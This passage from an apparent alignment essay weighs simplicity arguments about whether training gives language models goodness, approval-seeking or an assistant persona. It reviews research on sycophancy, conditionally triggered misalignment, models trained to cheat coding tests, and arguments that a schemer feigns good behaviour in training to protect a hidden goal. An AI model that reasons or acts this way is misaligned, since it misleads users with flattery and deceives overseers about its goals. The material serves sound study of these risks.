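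The unrelated directions still create a problem for simplicity arguments. If a model has one mechanism for being good when it gives advice and another for being good when it writes code, "the pointer cost of goodness" might not be a single number. Goodness could need two pointers, or one general enough to cover both situations.

### Can researchers separate flattery from honest agreement?

Work on sycophancy comes closest to separating approval from goodness. When a user makes a true claim, an honest model and a flattering model both agree. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) tests whether honest and flattering agreement differ inside the model, and whether both differ from praise.

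The researchers used simple facts and sums that the model could get right when asked neutrally. If a user said that 18 − 12 is 5 and asked what the model thought, the researchers counted an answer of 5 as sycophantic agreement. If the user said 6, they counted the model's agreement as genuine. In either case, "You are brilliant" counted as sycophantic praise if the model added it.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about .99. The similarity fell to about .07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. Praise had its own direction in all layers. The model seems to start with a general signal for agreement and later distinguish true claims from false ones.

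Steering also affected the behaviours separately. Steering Qwen3-30B along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed how often it agreed with false claims by 16.6 percentage points, averaged across its layers. Neither of the other behaviours changed by more than 1.0 point on average. The behaviours were less separate in a smaller Llama model, where steering along the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

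The researchers then removed everything their method could find for one behaviour and checked whether they could still detect the others. In the later layers, detection failed only for the behaviour they had removed. Steering also remained selective after they removed the directions for the other two behaviours.

The results held up on harder questions and in longer conversations, although the effects were smaller. Vennemeyer and colleagues looked only for linear directions and had no realistic test of praise. They also note that sycophancy includes other behaviours, such as emotional validation.

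If this separation generalises, approval may not be one thing either. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. A model could therefore tell the bakery owner that the rent is missing and still call the plan brilliant. Training it to stop agreeing with false claims wouldn't necessarily stop it from overpraising. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) suggests that different forms of flattery may be blends of personality traits. For example, one form might combine high social self-esteem and patience with low modesty. If this hypothesis is right, approval would share internal mechanisms with whatever character the model was playing.

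*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports a less clear result. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B both sides of an argument in separate conversations. If the model agreed with one user that cats are better than dogs and with another that dogs are better than cats, it was probably just being agreeable. He then extracted a direction from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, and used it to make the model disagree more.

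Steering cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 14%. The activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in clearly different regions, but the steering direction affected both because it overlapped with them about equally. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be readable in a model's activations without being controllable through them.

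The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Buchan mixed both kinds of agreement when he extracted his direction, while Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled them separately. They also studied different behaviours. Buchan's model took both sides on cats and dogs, but almost never agreed that the Earth was flat. Agreeing about a matter of taste may use a different mechanism from agreeing with a false sum.

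Buchan also found that flattery depended on the role he gave the model. When he told it to act as a friend having a casual chat, it agreed with both sides of the sycophantic topics 93% of the time. It did so 5% of the time without that role, and 2% of the time when told to act as an expert giving an honest assessment. In this model, at least, a small change of character could almost eliminate approval-seeking, so any measurement of approval-seeking had to specify the character.

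### What would a decisive test look like?

None of these studies tested all three value targets together. A decisive test would remove each target in turn and check whether the other two remained intact. This requires measuring each target independently of the other two. The table gives one possible design.

| Target removed | What should decline | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Warnings that help users but lower the model's score | Fitting answers to raters' tastes; the assistant's manner and identity |
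| Approval | Fitting answers to raters' tastes | Unpopular warnings; the assistant's manner and identity |
| Persona | The assistant's manner and identity | Unpopular warnings; fitting answers to raters' tastes |

The model would also have to keep its knowledge. After researchers removed approval, it should still be able to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer, even though it no longer tried to give that answer. Otherwise, they might only have removed its ability to predict raters' preferences. After they removed goodness, the model should still be able to work out that the bakery can't pay its rent.

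Researchers would also need to test, for every pair of targets, whether each affects the other, because in earlier work moral value affected grammar but not vice versa. They would need to repeat the test in different formats, since a direction found in chat may not work in code. They should try erasing an attribute as well as reversing it. Cho and colleagues could get reliable effects only by reversing, which can disturb other behaviours by pushing the model towards the opposite extreme.

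If all three removals worked, there would at least be three separate things to compare in that model, although we still wouldn't know how simple each one was. If goodness and the persona always disappeared together, we might have to compare approval with the combination of the other two. A failure to separate them would be harder to interpret, because a more precise method than removing a single direction might still succeed.

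Even a perfect ablation test couldn't settle whether goodness is part of the persona by definition. To check that the persona survives the removal of goodness, researchers have to measure the persona by something else, such as how the model talks and what it calls itself. Somebody who thinks the assistant is good by definition would say that a polite, competent model with no goodness is no longer the assistant.

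## What if training leaves a mixture and not one target?

Even if researchers could cleanly separate goodness, approval and persona inside a model, training might leave it with more than one of them. All three would lead the model to write the same spreadsheet formula, so a model influenced by all three scores as well as a model with a single target. A *mixture* is a learned result in which several targets influence the model, either because each has some weight or because different targets apply in different contexts. The simplicity argument allows for only one target.

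### Four ways to be mixed

In a *weighted sum*, the model in effect scores each possible answer on every target and adds up the weighted scores. Kokotajlo calls this a weighted compromise and compares it to a person who balances a career and a family against giving to charity. Suppose a model can answer the bakery owner with pure praise, a blunt warning, or praise followed by a question about the rent. These answers score 0, 10 and 8 on goodness, and 10, 2 and 8 on approval. A model that aims only at goodness gives the warning, and one that aims only at approval gives the praise. With equal weights the totals are 10, 12 and 16, so the model picks the third answer, even though it doesn't score highest on either target. The assistant character might say roughly the same thing, so a mixture of goodness and approval could easily be mistaken for the persona.

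A model can also *switch by context*, pursuing one target in some situations and another elsewhere. Kokotajlo gives the example of a company that maximises profit but would drop everything to provide relief if a disaster struck in front of its staff. A company balancing the two aims would also send some of its profits to disasters elsewhere, or at least prepare for one nearby, but a company that switches does neither. The same test works for a model that is honest with a restaurant owner about money but flatters them about the menu. Suppose the owner has misspelled "bruschetta" and wouldn't mind hearing about it. A model that switches will praise the menu without mentioning the error, while a weighted model will probably point it out, because the correction does some good and would barely reduce the owner's approval.

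The condition for switching between targets can be subtle. Kokotajlo imagines a model that thinks of itself as following its developer's written rules, but has persuaded itself that this usually means doing whatever scores well. It accepts a lower score to follow the rules only when they are too explicit to rationalise away, in perhaps 5% of cases.

A *patchwork of narrow habits* contains no general target. The model might have learned to open with a strength, to check budgets for missing costs, and to apologise when a user sounds annoyed. Its answer to the bakery owner then depends on which habits the wording triggers. It might flag the missing rent in a table but miss it in a paragraph, which would be odd for a model whose target was either the owner's welfare or the owner's approval.

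Finally, a model may be *uncertain over several characters*. If c stands for a character the model could play, the chance of an answer is

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt}).$$

If you asked such a model about the bakery a hundred times, you might get 70 frank answers, 30 gushing ones and hardly any in between. The first sentence of each answer would usually determine whether the rest was frank or gushing. A weighted model would instead give fairly similar answers each time, praising the plan and mentioning the rent. The mixture of frank and gushing answers fits the persona selection model most naturally, because on that view each answer comes from a character with its own aims.

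All four kinds of mixture can produce the same average rate of flattery, so a sycophancy score can't distinguish them. You would have to look at how the model's answers vary between repeated runs and between wordings, and whether it serves both targets when it can easily do so.

### Three features that always agree

A model with only three weights is enough to show that some measures of simplicity favour a mixture. Let g, a and p be an answer's scores for goodness, approval and persona, and let the model compute

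$$\text{output} = w_g\,g + w_a\,a + w_p\,p.$$

In every training example the three scores are equal, and the correct output is that number. The model therefore fits the data perfectly whenever its weights add up to 1, whether all the weight is on goodness or it is split in some other way.

One measure of simplicity is the squared norm, the sum of the squared weights. It is 1² = 1 for a pure target and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, the lowest possible value, for an even split among three targets. By this measure, the even split is simplest, and any mixture with positive weights is simpler than a pure target.

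The absolute-value norm adds up the sizes of the weights without squaring them. Every split without negative weights has a norm of 1, so pure targets and mixtures all tie. A third measure counts how many weights aren't zero. A pure target scores lower than a mixture on this measure, but all three pure targets score 1, so the count doesn't determine which of them is simplest.

Now suppose approval varies twice as much as the other two features, so that the model receives 2a where it used to receive a. The weights must now satisfy

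$$w_g + 2w_a + w_p = 1.$$

The smallest squared norm comes from weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6. Approval contributes 2 × 1/3, or two thirds, to the output, although the training answers are the same as before. The table gives each feature's share of the output under the simplest solution.

| Measure of simplicity | All features on the same scale | Approval doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | One third each | Approval two thirds, the others one sixth each |
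| Absolute-value norm | Any split without negative weights | Approval alone |
| Number of non-zero weights | Any one target alone | Any one target alone |

For the squared norm, each feature's share is proportional to the square of its scale. If approval's scale were three times that of each of the other two features, its share would be 9/11, or about 82%.

The shares matter when the targets conflict. Suppose that in the bakery case, on the original scale, the warning scores 1 point higher than praise on goodness, 1 point lower on approval and half a point higher on persona. If each target has a one-third share, the warning wins by 1/6 of a point. After the doubling, praise wins by 5/12 of a point, so the model's advice reverses even though the change of scale had no effect on any training answer.

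### Which measure does training use?

For a model this simple, gradient descent gives a reason to choose the squared norm over other measures. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, explains that gradient descent on a linear model of this kind ends at the solution nearest its starting point in straight-line distance. If the weights start at zero, that solution has the smallest squared norm. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature. Doubling approval therefore makes its weight grow twice as fast, and each unit of that weight also adds twice as much to the output, so approval contributes four times as much as either rival.

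The mixture depends on the starting weights. If persona starts with a weight of 0.7, goodness and approval start at zero, and the features are back on the same scale, training adds the remaining 0.3 in equal shares of 0.1, and persona ends with 80% of the influence. An unequal start is more realistic, since post-training starts from a base model that is already good at playing characters.

One extra layer can change the result. In a *diagonal linear network*, each weight is a product of several parameters, though the output is still a weighted sum of the features. In the simplest version, every weight is the square of one parameter, so each weight grows in proportion to its own current size as well as to its feature, and an early lead compounds. If all three weights start at one millionth and approval has twice the scale of the other two features, the other two weights are still below a thousandth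 when approval's weight reaches about a half. Approval then has about 99.9% of the influence instead of two thirds.

If the features all have the same scale, the three weights grow at the same rate and keep their starting ratio, so this network ends up with a mixture of targets. If approval's weight began at two millionths and the others at one millionth each, approval ends with half the influence and the others with a quarter each.

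*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) describes how the bias in these networks moves from the squared norm towards the absolute-value norm as the starting weights shrink, and how widening the network acts like starting with larger weights. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that deeper versions starting from infinitesimally small weights minimise a modified absolute-value norm. So a researcher could make training more likely to leave one target instead of a mixture by shrinking the starting weights, without changing the data or the targets.

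A language model is much less predictable than this. Training changes its features, including how much they vary. It also has nonlinear units, and *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (2022) cites a result suggesting that no formula of this type may capture the bias of even a two-layer ReLU network. Vardi adds that the bias of networks with residual connections, which let information skip layers, is poorly understood, and transformers have these connections throughout. So nobody can yet derive from theory whether post-training concentrates influence on one target or spreads it over several.

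### Who expects a mixture?

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory* in 2022 to explain how people come to value things. *shard theory is it true for humans* summarises their example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab the juice pouch, then to move around to find it, and then to think about where it might be. These episodes produce a cluster of habits and preferences about juice, which becomes active when juice is relevant. Pope and Turner call these clusters shards and describe human values as "sets of contextually activated heuristics".

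When several shards are active at once, each makes the model more or less likely to choose a given plan. Shard theory therefore combines switching with a weighted sum, because the context determines which shards are active and their strengths determine the outcome. A model might have one shard that activates when a user sounds excited and another that activates when money is at stake, and the bakery prompt would activate both.

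Language models also learn through reinforcement, so they might acquire values in a similar way. But this is an argument by analogy, and a pretrained model, unlike a baby, may have a general concept of goodness before it receives its first reward.

The *behavioral selection model*, from Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, begins with the selection process instead. Training strengthens the internal patterns that lead to highly rated behaviour, so it should favour motivations that cause their own survival. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists three families of motivation that could all do this about equally well. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something very close to it, such as a high reward. Schemers want to be selected as a means to some further goal. *Optimal kludges* are collections of narrower motivations that together produce the behaviour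 that training selects.

A kludge for a chat assistant might combine a liking for correct sums, a habit of complimenting the user and a tendency to write code that passes the visible tests. None of these represents "do what raters score highly", but together they may score as well as a model with exactly that target. Which family emerges depends on what Redwood Research calls implicit priors, which play the role of inductive bias here and could include simplicity. Redwood's model therefore leaves open whether a single goal or a kludge is more likely, and Redwood expects real motivations to be less clear-cut than any of its idealised types.

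Kokotajlo made a forecast about Agent-3, a hypothetical AI system that can do the work of human research engineers. He gave an 80% chance that switching between goals would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour, and a 40% chance that weighted compromises would. One of his colleagues gave 90% to each. Kokotajlo's probabilities for six simpler kinds of goal, such as following written rules or seeking reward, add up to 260%, which makes sense only if several can be prominent at the same time. The forecasters describe themselves as extremely uncertain about these judgements, but the forecast shows that people can worry a good deal about AI goals without expecting a single goal to dominate.

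### The network that wanted cheese and a corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of a mixture. They studied a network with 3.5 million parameters, small by current standards, that other researchers had trained to find cheese in random mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" earned nearly the same reward. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues moved the cheese to test which of the two the network had learned.

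The researchers used about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes and otherwise often headed for the corner. Using three measurements of distance, the researchers could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same.

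In one layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Changing just one of 32,768 activations often sent the network towards an empty part of the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the network more effectively, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

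Simplicity arguments are about cases like this one, where two targets fit the training almost equally well. One target was presumably simpler for the network, but the network acquired both. Predictions from the distance measurements made only about 40% fewer errors than the constant guess, so much of the choice remains unexplained. It also isn't clear whether the mixture was a rule or a weighted sum. Kokotajlo describes a maze network of this sort as following a rule under which it goes to the corner, or to the cheese if it is already at the corner. A pull that grows as the cheese gets closer would look more like a weighted sum. The network was also trained from scratch, so it is only weak evidence about pretrained models.

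### A default character and its variations

Evidence from language models suggests a mixture with a common core. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour even when instructions call for a different character. In one test, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests. Without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message), the trained model accepted all of them. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none under the same prompt. Both the new default and the instruction therefore influenced the model's behaviour.

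In the main experiment, the researchers taught two small models four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. They trained a separate copy of each model for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, making 120 copies in all. Some prompts described a generic helpful assistant, and others described more unusual characters. They then measured how narrowly each behaviour had spread by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt.

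Before any of this training, they had also measured how far the model's average activations under each prompt were from its activations with no added prompt. Greater distance predicted narrower spread later, with a correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, of .72 for Qwen3-4B and .59 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. So flattery tends to become a general trait when the model learns it under a prompt close to the default, and to stay with the character when the model learns it as a more distant one.

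The target's simplicity doesn't easily explain this difference. "Flatter people" seems simpler than "flatter people when the system prompt makes you a playful mentor", and both fit training that uses only that prompt. A general preference for the simpler rule would always favour the behaviour spreading widely. The relevant measure could plausibly be how much the model has to change, since a distant character may be easier to change by itself. But that measure would depend on the system prompt used in training as well as on the target.

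Zhao and colleagues studied only fixed system prompts and don't know whether the pattern holds when context builds up over a long conversation. They also present the distance as a way to rank prompts, not to predict how far a particular behaviour will spread.

### Does one goal need less machinery?

Defenders of a single target can argue that a general goal replaces many special rules. Redwood Research makes a version of this argument for both fitness-seekers and schemers. A motivation that applies in every context is reinforced in more circumstances than a narrow one, and regularisation or a simplicity bias may also favour it.

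Suppose each narrow habit covers one kind of situation and takes 20 bits to specify, while a general goal takes 300 bits because the model has to connect it to its planning. Once training covers more than 15 kinds of situation, the goal takes fewer bits than the habits. For a thousand kinds, the habits take 20,000 bits and the goal still takes 300. This is a good argument against a large collection of habits, provided that the model plans well enough to work out what the goal requires each time. A pretrained model complicates this calculation, since it has already picked up many habits from text and may need only a small change to strengthen them.

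The argument is much weaker against the other kinds of mixture. In a weighted sum, every part applies everywhere. Every training example reinforced all three weights in the linear model, so breadth gave none of them an advantage. Switching between two targets needs only a second pointer and a condition. If these take 12 bits and 8 bits, the mixture needs 20 more bits than a single target. Under the halving rule, that makes the single target about a million times as likely as the mixture, but under Carlsmith's rule 20 bits hardly matter.

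### Would more training merge the parts?

A mixture could also be temporary. Developers keep training their models, and later examples might expose conflicts between its parts and resolve them.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested something close to this. They made GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 emergently misaligned by training them to write insecure code, then trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding task.

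Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar effect. With 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers asked it to format its answers as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned. In another experiment, the only harmful examples were recipes that put poison in fish dishes. The resulting model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

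Even the triggering prompts produced bad answers only some of the time, so these models seem to have been mixed between runs as well as between contexts. The model could fit good examples about road trips without changing what it did at sea. The researchers found that measures like these often lower the rate of bad behaviour under the triggers too, but the extra training didn't leave the models with a single character.

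Training that directly connects different contexts can make a model behave more similarly across them. Zhao and colleagues trained a model under a playful-mentor prompt to continue 8,000 pieces of web text exactly as it would with no added prompt. When they later taught it to cheat on coding tests under the mentor prompt, the gap between its cheating rate under that prompt and under other prompts fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. The gap for flattery fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points, but the gap for the goblin behavior fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

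They could also limit how far a trained behaviour spread to other contexts. When they taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under a generic assistant prompt, it also mentioned them in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. Adding a penalty for changing the model's default behaviour cut this to 4.5% without weakening the trained behaviour under the training prompt. Whether a mixture persists therefore depends a good deal on what developers choose to train.

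A more capable model might merge the parts by thinking about them. If it noticed it was honest about rent and dishonest about menus, it might decide that one was a mistake. Redwood Research considers how reflection could change a model that mainly seeks reward but also has some weak long-term goals. The long-term goals seem somewhat likely to prevail, because a desire for reward now gives the model little reason to preserve that desire for later. A concept like reward may also stop being useful when the model considers situations very unlike its training.

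Neither of these reasons concerns which goal is easier to specify, so the simplest part of a mixture could easily lose. Reflection also might not settle anything. Kokotajlo points out that two friends who say they share the same values can disagree sharply once a philosophy class gives them strange enough cases, and that a slightly different framing might have changed either one's mind. A model's reflection could depend just as much on how a question happens to be worded.

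### Can a mixture be one of the candidates?

The most direct reply is to count mixtures as candidate targets. "Two thirds approval, one sixth goodness, one sixth persona" has a description length, just as approval does. Even with more candidates, the question of which target is simplest may still have a definite answer.

Describing a mixture requires choosing how precisely to state its weights, but this choice has little effect on the probability of getting some mixture. In steps of 1%, there are 5,151 ways to divide influence among three targets, including the three pure ones, so naming one takes about 12.3 bits. Under the halving rule, this makes each division about five thousand times less likely than it would be if stating its weights took no bits. But there are also about five thousand divisions, so the probability of getting some mixture hardly changes. Steps of 0.1% give 501,501 divisions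 and a correspondingly longer code, and the two effects cancel again.

A mixture's disadvantage against a single target depends on how many bits it takes to specify the additional targets. Two more pointers of 12 bits each would put a three-way mixture at a disadvantage of about 17 million to one. If goodness and persona together take only 3 more bits to specify once the model has a pointer to approval, the disadvantage is eight to one. Entanglement between the targets therefore makes mixtures simpler, and under a measure like the squared norm, a mixture can be the simplest candidate.

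So the reply works for weighted sums, and for switching if someone specifies the possible conditions. The answer may be something like "mostly persona, with more approval when the user is excited", which helps predict behaviour but isn't one of the three original targets. For a model uncertain over characters, the reply also needs a list of characters and their probabilities under each prompt. The reply fits a patchwork least well, because the shortest description of a patchwork may be a list of habits that doesn't include goodness, approval or persona. Adding that list to the candidates changes the question to which program is simplest, and the simplest program may not have a value target.

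## Which simplicity arguments do these objections weaken?

Some arguments that mention simplicity are predictions of what training will produce, while others are only warnings that it could go wrong. Unlike the warnings, the predictions need all four assumptions behind the simplicity argument: a measure of simplicity, distinct candidates, a single simplest candidate, and a training process that favours whatever the measure ranks as simplest.

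### The schemer's free choice of goal

The best-known pessimistic argument comes from Hubinger, who explains it with an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. In the analogy, the Christian God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he has decided to do whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal, who argued that belief in God is a good bet, follows it because he expects punishment if he doesn't. All three behave perfectly. A model like Jesus has the developers' objective built in, a model like Luther has a pointer to it, and a model like Pascal is a schemer.

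Specifying a Jesus requires writing out the developers' whole objective, and specifying a Luther requires a pointer that picks out the right thing in every case. A Pascal, the schemer, can have any long-term goal, so its goal might be as short as "gold coins". That goal stays short however complicated the developers' objective becomes, so Hubinger concludes that the schemer is the simplest of the three when the objective is complex enough.

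If the gap kept growing as the objective got more complicated, it would eventually exceed any fixed disagreement between two languages, which would answer the encoding objection. But the gap has to grow only for a Jesus, a model that encodes the objective directly. A model that already understands what its developers want can use a pointer to it, which needn't get longer as the concept gets more complicated. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, adds that the objective may be simple anyway, since developers could train a model just to collect gold coins.

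Carlsmith's repaired version compares the lengths of pointers to goals. He pictures concepts as numbered database entries. Suppose the developers' objective is entry 12,634 and reward is entry 35,364. If any other goal that could motivate scheming is among the first hundred entries, its number has at most 7 binary digits, compared with 14 for the objective, so the halving rule makes it at least 128 times as likely. The numbers are invented, but this version holds up fairly well against the encoding objection, because even if another language put the concepts in a different order, there are so many scheming goals that one would probably still be near the front.

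The weak point is the assumption that training favours short pointers strongly enough to outweigh the extra reasoning a schemer does about when to behave. Hubinger thinks this reasoning takes time but adds no length, because the model can work out what its developers want while it runs. He doesn't expect a preference for fast models to prevent scheming, and cites a translation experiment in which the smallest models that could fit the training data generalised worst. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning could also take up parameters, which would reduce a simplicity advantage he already considers small.

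Carlsmith points out that a very strong preference for simple goals may also leave a model with no reason to scheme. A schemer behaves well so that training won't change its goal, but good behaviour doesn't protect the goal if training keeps simplifying it anyway. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger answers that the model should still play along, in case it turns out to be the one that training favours. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would think training might favour it if it could tell that its goal wasn't the simplest.

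### Is approval simpler because the ratings record it?

Another pessimistic argument is that ratings record what raters approve of, so a model that aims at approval can use them as they are, while a model that aims at goodness has to correct them.

This argument confuses what the data record with what is short to describe. Suppose a pupil learns addition from an answer key with a few misprints. "The correct sum" is a shorter rule than the one that matches the key, which is "the correct sum, except on page 12, where 7 + 8 is 51". Similarly, if raters are usually right, an exact description of their approval may be a description of goodness plus a list of exceptions.

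A pretrained model might avoid the list by pointing at its concept of the raters. But it would still have to point at something specific, and "approval" could mean the recorded score, the rater's opinion, or what the rater would say after checking the bakery's rent. The last of these is close to goodness. Hubinger notes that a model could also understand "the reward signal" in several ways, such as a mathematical function or the values in some transistors. He thinks models are unlikely to care about the literal reward signal, because it is usually complex to specify in terms of the model's environment. Overlapping definitions therefore weaken this argument more than the choice of language does.

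The best repair is to stop appealing to simplicity. In their report on a different problem, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, observe that if people ever make a mistake when labelling data, training favours a model that copies the mistake. The advantage could be large. Suppose there are 30,000 comparisons, and raters get 1% of them wrong in ways that a good model of the raters could predict. A learner that expects only good answers to win has to treat those 300 ratings as noise. For an ideal learner, the cost is

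$$30{,}000 \times H(0.01) \approx 30{,}000 \times 0.081 \approx 2{,}400 \text{ bits},$$

where H(0.01) is the average number of bits needed to say whether a given rating is one of the mistakes. A ten-bit difference in simplicity is tiny by comparison. Random slips of the mouse wouldn't count, since knowing the raters doesn't help to predict them. Gradient descent isn't an ideal learner either, so 2,400 is only a rough guide. But predictable errors can favour approval even if goodness is the simpler target.

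### Reporting the truth or imitating a person

The main example in Christiano and colleagues' report is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, works out what will happen in the vault and what its camera will show. A second network, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer.

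The reporter could become what Christiano and colleagues call a *direct translator*, which translates the predictor's knowledge into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which computes what a person watching the video would believe. In training, the two give identical answers. If a robber later takes the diamond and shows the camera a false picture, the translator will report that the diamond is gone, while the simulator will report that it is safe.

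Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether gradient descent would find the simulator or the translator, though people sometimes summarise their worry as "the simulator is simpler". They want a training strategy that works even in the worst case, so one plausible case in which a strategy fails is enough to reject it. Similarly, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), which reviews 197 proposed solutions, raises several objections that apply where the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator.

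One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. The Center replied that a simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary without being any more honest. If imitating a person is much easier than translating, this kind of imitation is also easier than translating.

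The encoding objection only slightly weakens the warning. If the predictor represents the world very differently from people, translation could be extremely complicated, while the simulator needs only a model of how people reason. The simulator could then remain simpler under any reasonable choice of encoding. Using the warning as a forecast about today's assistants would require evidence that translation is that complicated. Language models learn from human writing, so many of their concepts may need little translation.

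The possibility of a mixture also weakens the forecast more than the warning. The Alignment Research Center expects that the best way to compress a predictor's state would use something like direct translation in some places and something more like imitation in others. A reporter that was honest about everything except hacked cameras wouldn't be a pure human simulator, but its owner could still lose the diamond.

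### Has the model already learned what is good?

John Wentworth gives the optimistic counterpart in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain trees, but you would need complicated instructions to find them. Many trained networks instead represent a tree with a single neuron or direction. Wentworth argues that this is because "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops details such as the position of each cell. A network with limited capacity needs such summaries to make predictions.

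He expects something similar for human values, and gives a 70% chance that a broad class of networks trained to predict will represent them in a way that is simple to pick out. Later training on human feedback could then use this representation instead of building a model of the feedback process. He gives that a 10–20% chance if the representation exists, which makes the whole path about 10% likely.

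The second step needs feedback that is good enough to point towards human values but too noisy to reveal how people produce it. Wentworth says such feedback may not exist. If 1% of the ratings contained predictable errors, as in the example above, goodness would need a simplicity advantage of about 2,400 bits to compensate, and a pointer is unlikely to save that many.

The choice of programming language hardly matters to Wentworth's argument, because the argument concerns how a network stores its concepts. It matters more what the concept of human values includes. Wentworth has since said that he meant the things people value, and that he is agnostic about whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction. A model might therefore need few bits to point to health and friendship but many more to weigh one against the other. Raters' approval could be a natural abstraction too. Repairing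 the argument would require comparing how many bits it takes to point to goodness and to approval in the same network, and the 70% figure is not such a comparison.

Optimists can also argue that the assistant character is the nearest fit, since post-training, as Marks and colleagues put it, probably adapts a character that the base model can already play. "Nearest" means closest to the starting point, so this argument doesn't need a programming language either. Researchers could perhaps test it, as suggested by the distances that Zhao and colleagues measured between system prompts. But an assistant who warns the bakery owner about the rent and one who gushes about the plan might be equally near, in which case the argument gives no reason to expect a good assistant. To fix this, researchers would have to list the possible characters and measure how far each is from the base model before post-training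 begins.

### Does counting goals mean anything?

In a 2024 essay, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized a related argument based on the number of possible goals. According to that argument, training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals could motivate scheming than would make a model do what its developers want.

Belrose and Pope replied with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers had trained a network to add two four-digit numbers, using 992 example problems. Almost none of the functions that fit those examples get even half of the remaining 100 million or so problems right. By the counting argument's logic, the network should have failed on new problems, but it generalised to them. Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every possibility is equally likely. Under that assumption, treating "it happens" and "it doesn't" as the two possibilities would give every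 event a 50% chance.

Hubinger responded that the parody counts functions when it should count ways of implementing them. As with the network of on/off parameters, a rule that fixes fewer bits can be implemented in more ways. If every program is 1,000 bits long, 2⁹⁵⁰ programs implement a straight line that takes 50 bits to specify, while at most 2⁵⁰⁰ memorise the points, which takes 500 bits. Counting programs therefore favours the line by a factor of at least 2⁴⁵⁰, and no longer predicts that networks will memorise their training data.

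This rescues the counting argument by turning it into a simplicity argument. In the comments, critics denied that this kind of framework is right for neural networks. Hubinger said he had used it because it was simple, and that he had no airtight proof that networks are likely to deceive.

In a later discussion, another commenter asked what counting goals adds if they are already weighted by simplicity. Counting accounts for the combined probability of similar outcomes, just as several pointers to one target add to its probability. Under the halving rule, a million scheming goals that each took ten more bits than goodness would together be about a thousand times as likely as goodness. So the number of goals matters, but you can't draw a conclusion from it without knowing how probable each goal is for the network.

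Carlsmith defended a looser version of the argument, on which scheming merely deserves substantial weight when we know little about what training favours. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It is reasonable to guess that he ate Chinese food. You then learn that he played golf last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. A simple count failed to predict his leisure activity, but that is little evidence about his taste in food.

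Similarly, the fact that networks don't memorise their data is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents memorising also prevents scheming. A bias towards simplicity is an obvious candidate for what prevents memorising, but pessimists think it favours schemers. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh a counting argument.

Belrose and Pope also reject the idea of a separate goal inside the model. They think talk of goals describes patterns of behaviour. If they are right, the sum in Hubinger's toy picture has no goal term, so optimists can't appeal to a simple pointer to goodness, and pessimists can't appeal to a simple pointer to gold coins. Carlsmith objects that people do seem to represent some goals explicitly, such as when they book a flight because they want to go to New York.

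The essay concludes that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument isn't enough to justify such a low number without positive evidence that training disfavours schemers. The essay mentions such evidence only briefly.

### Which side loses more?

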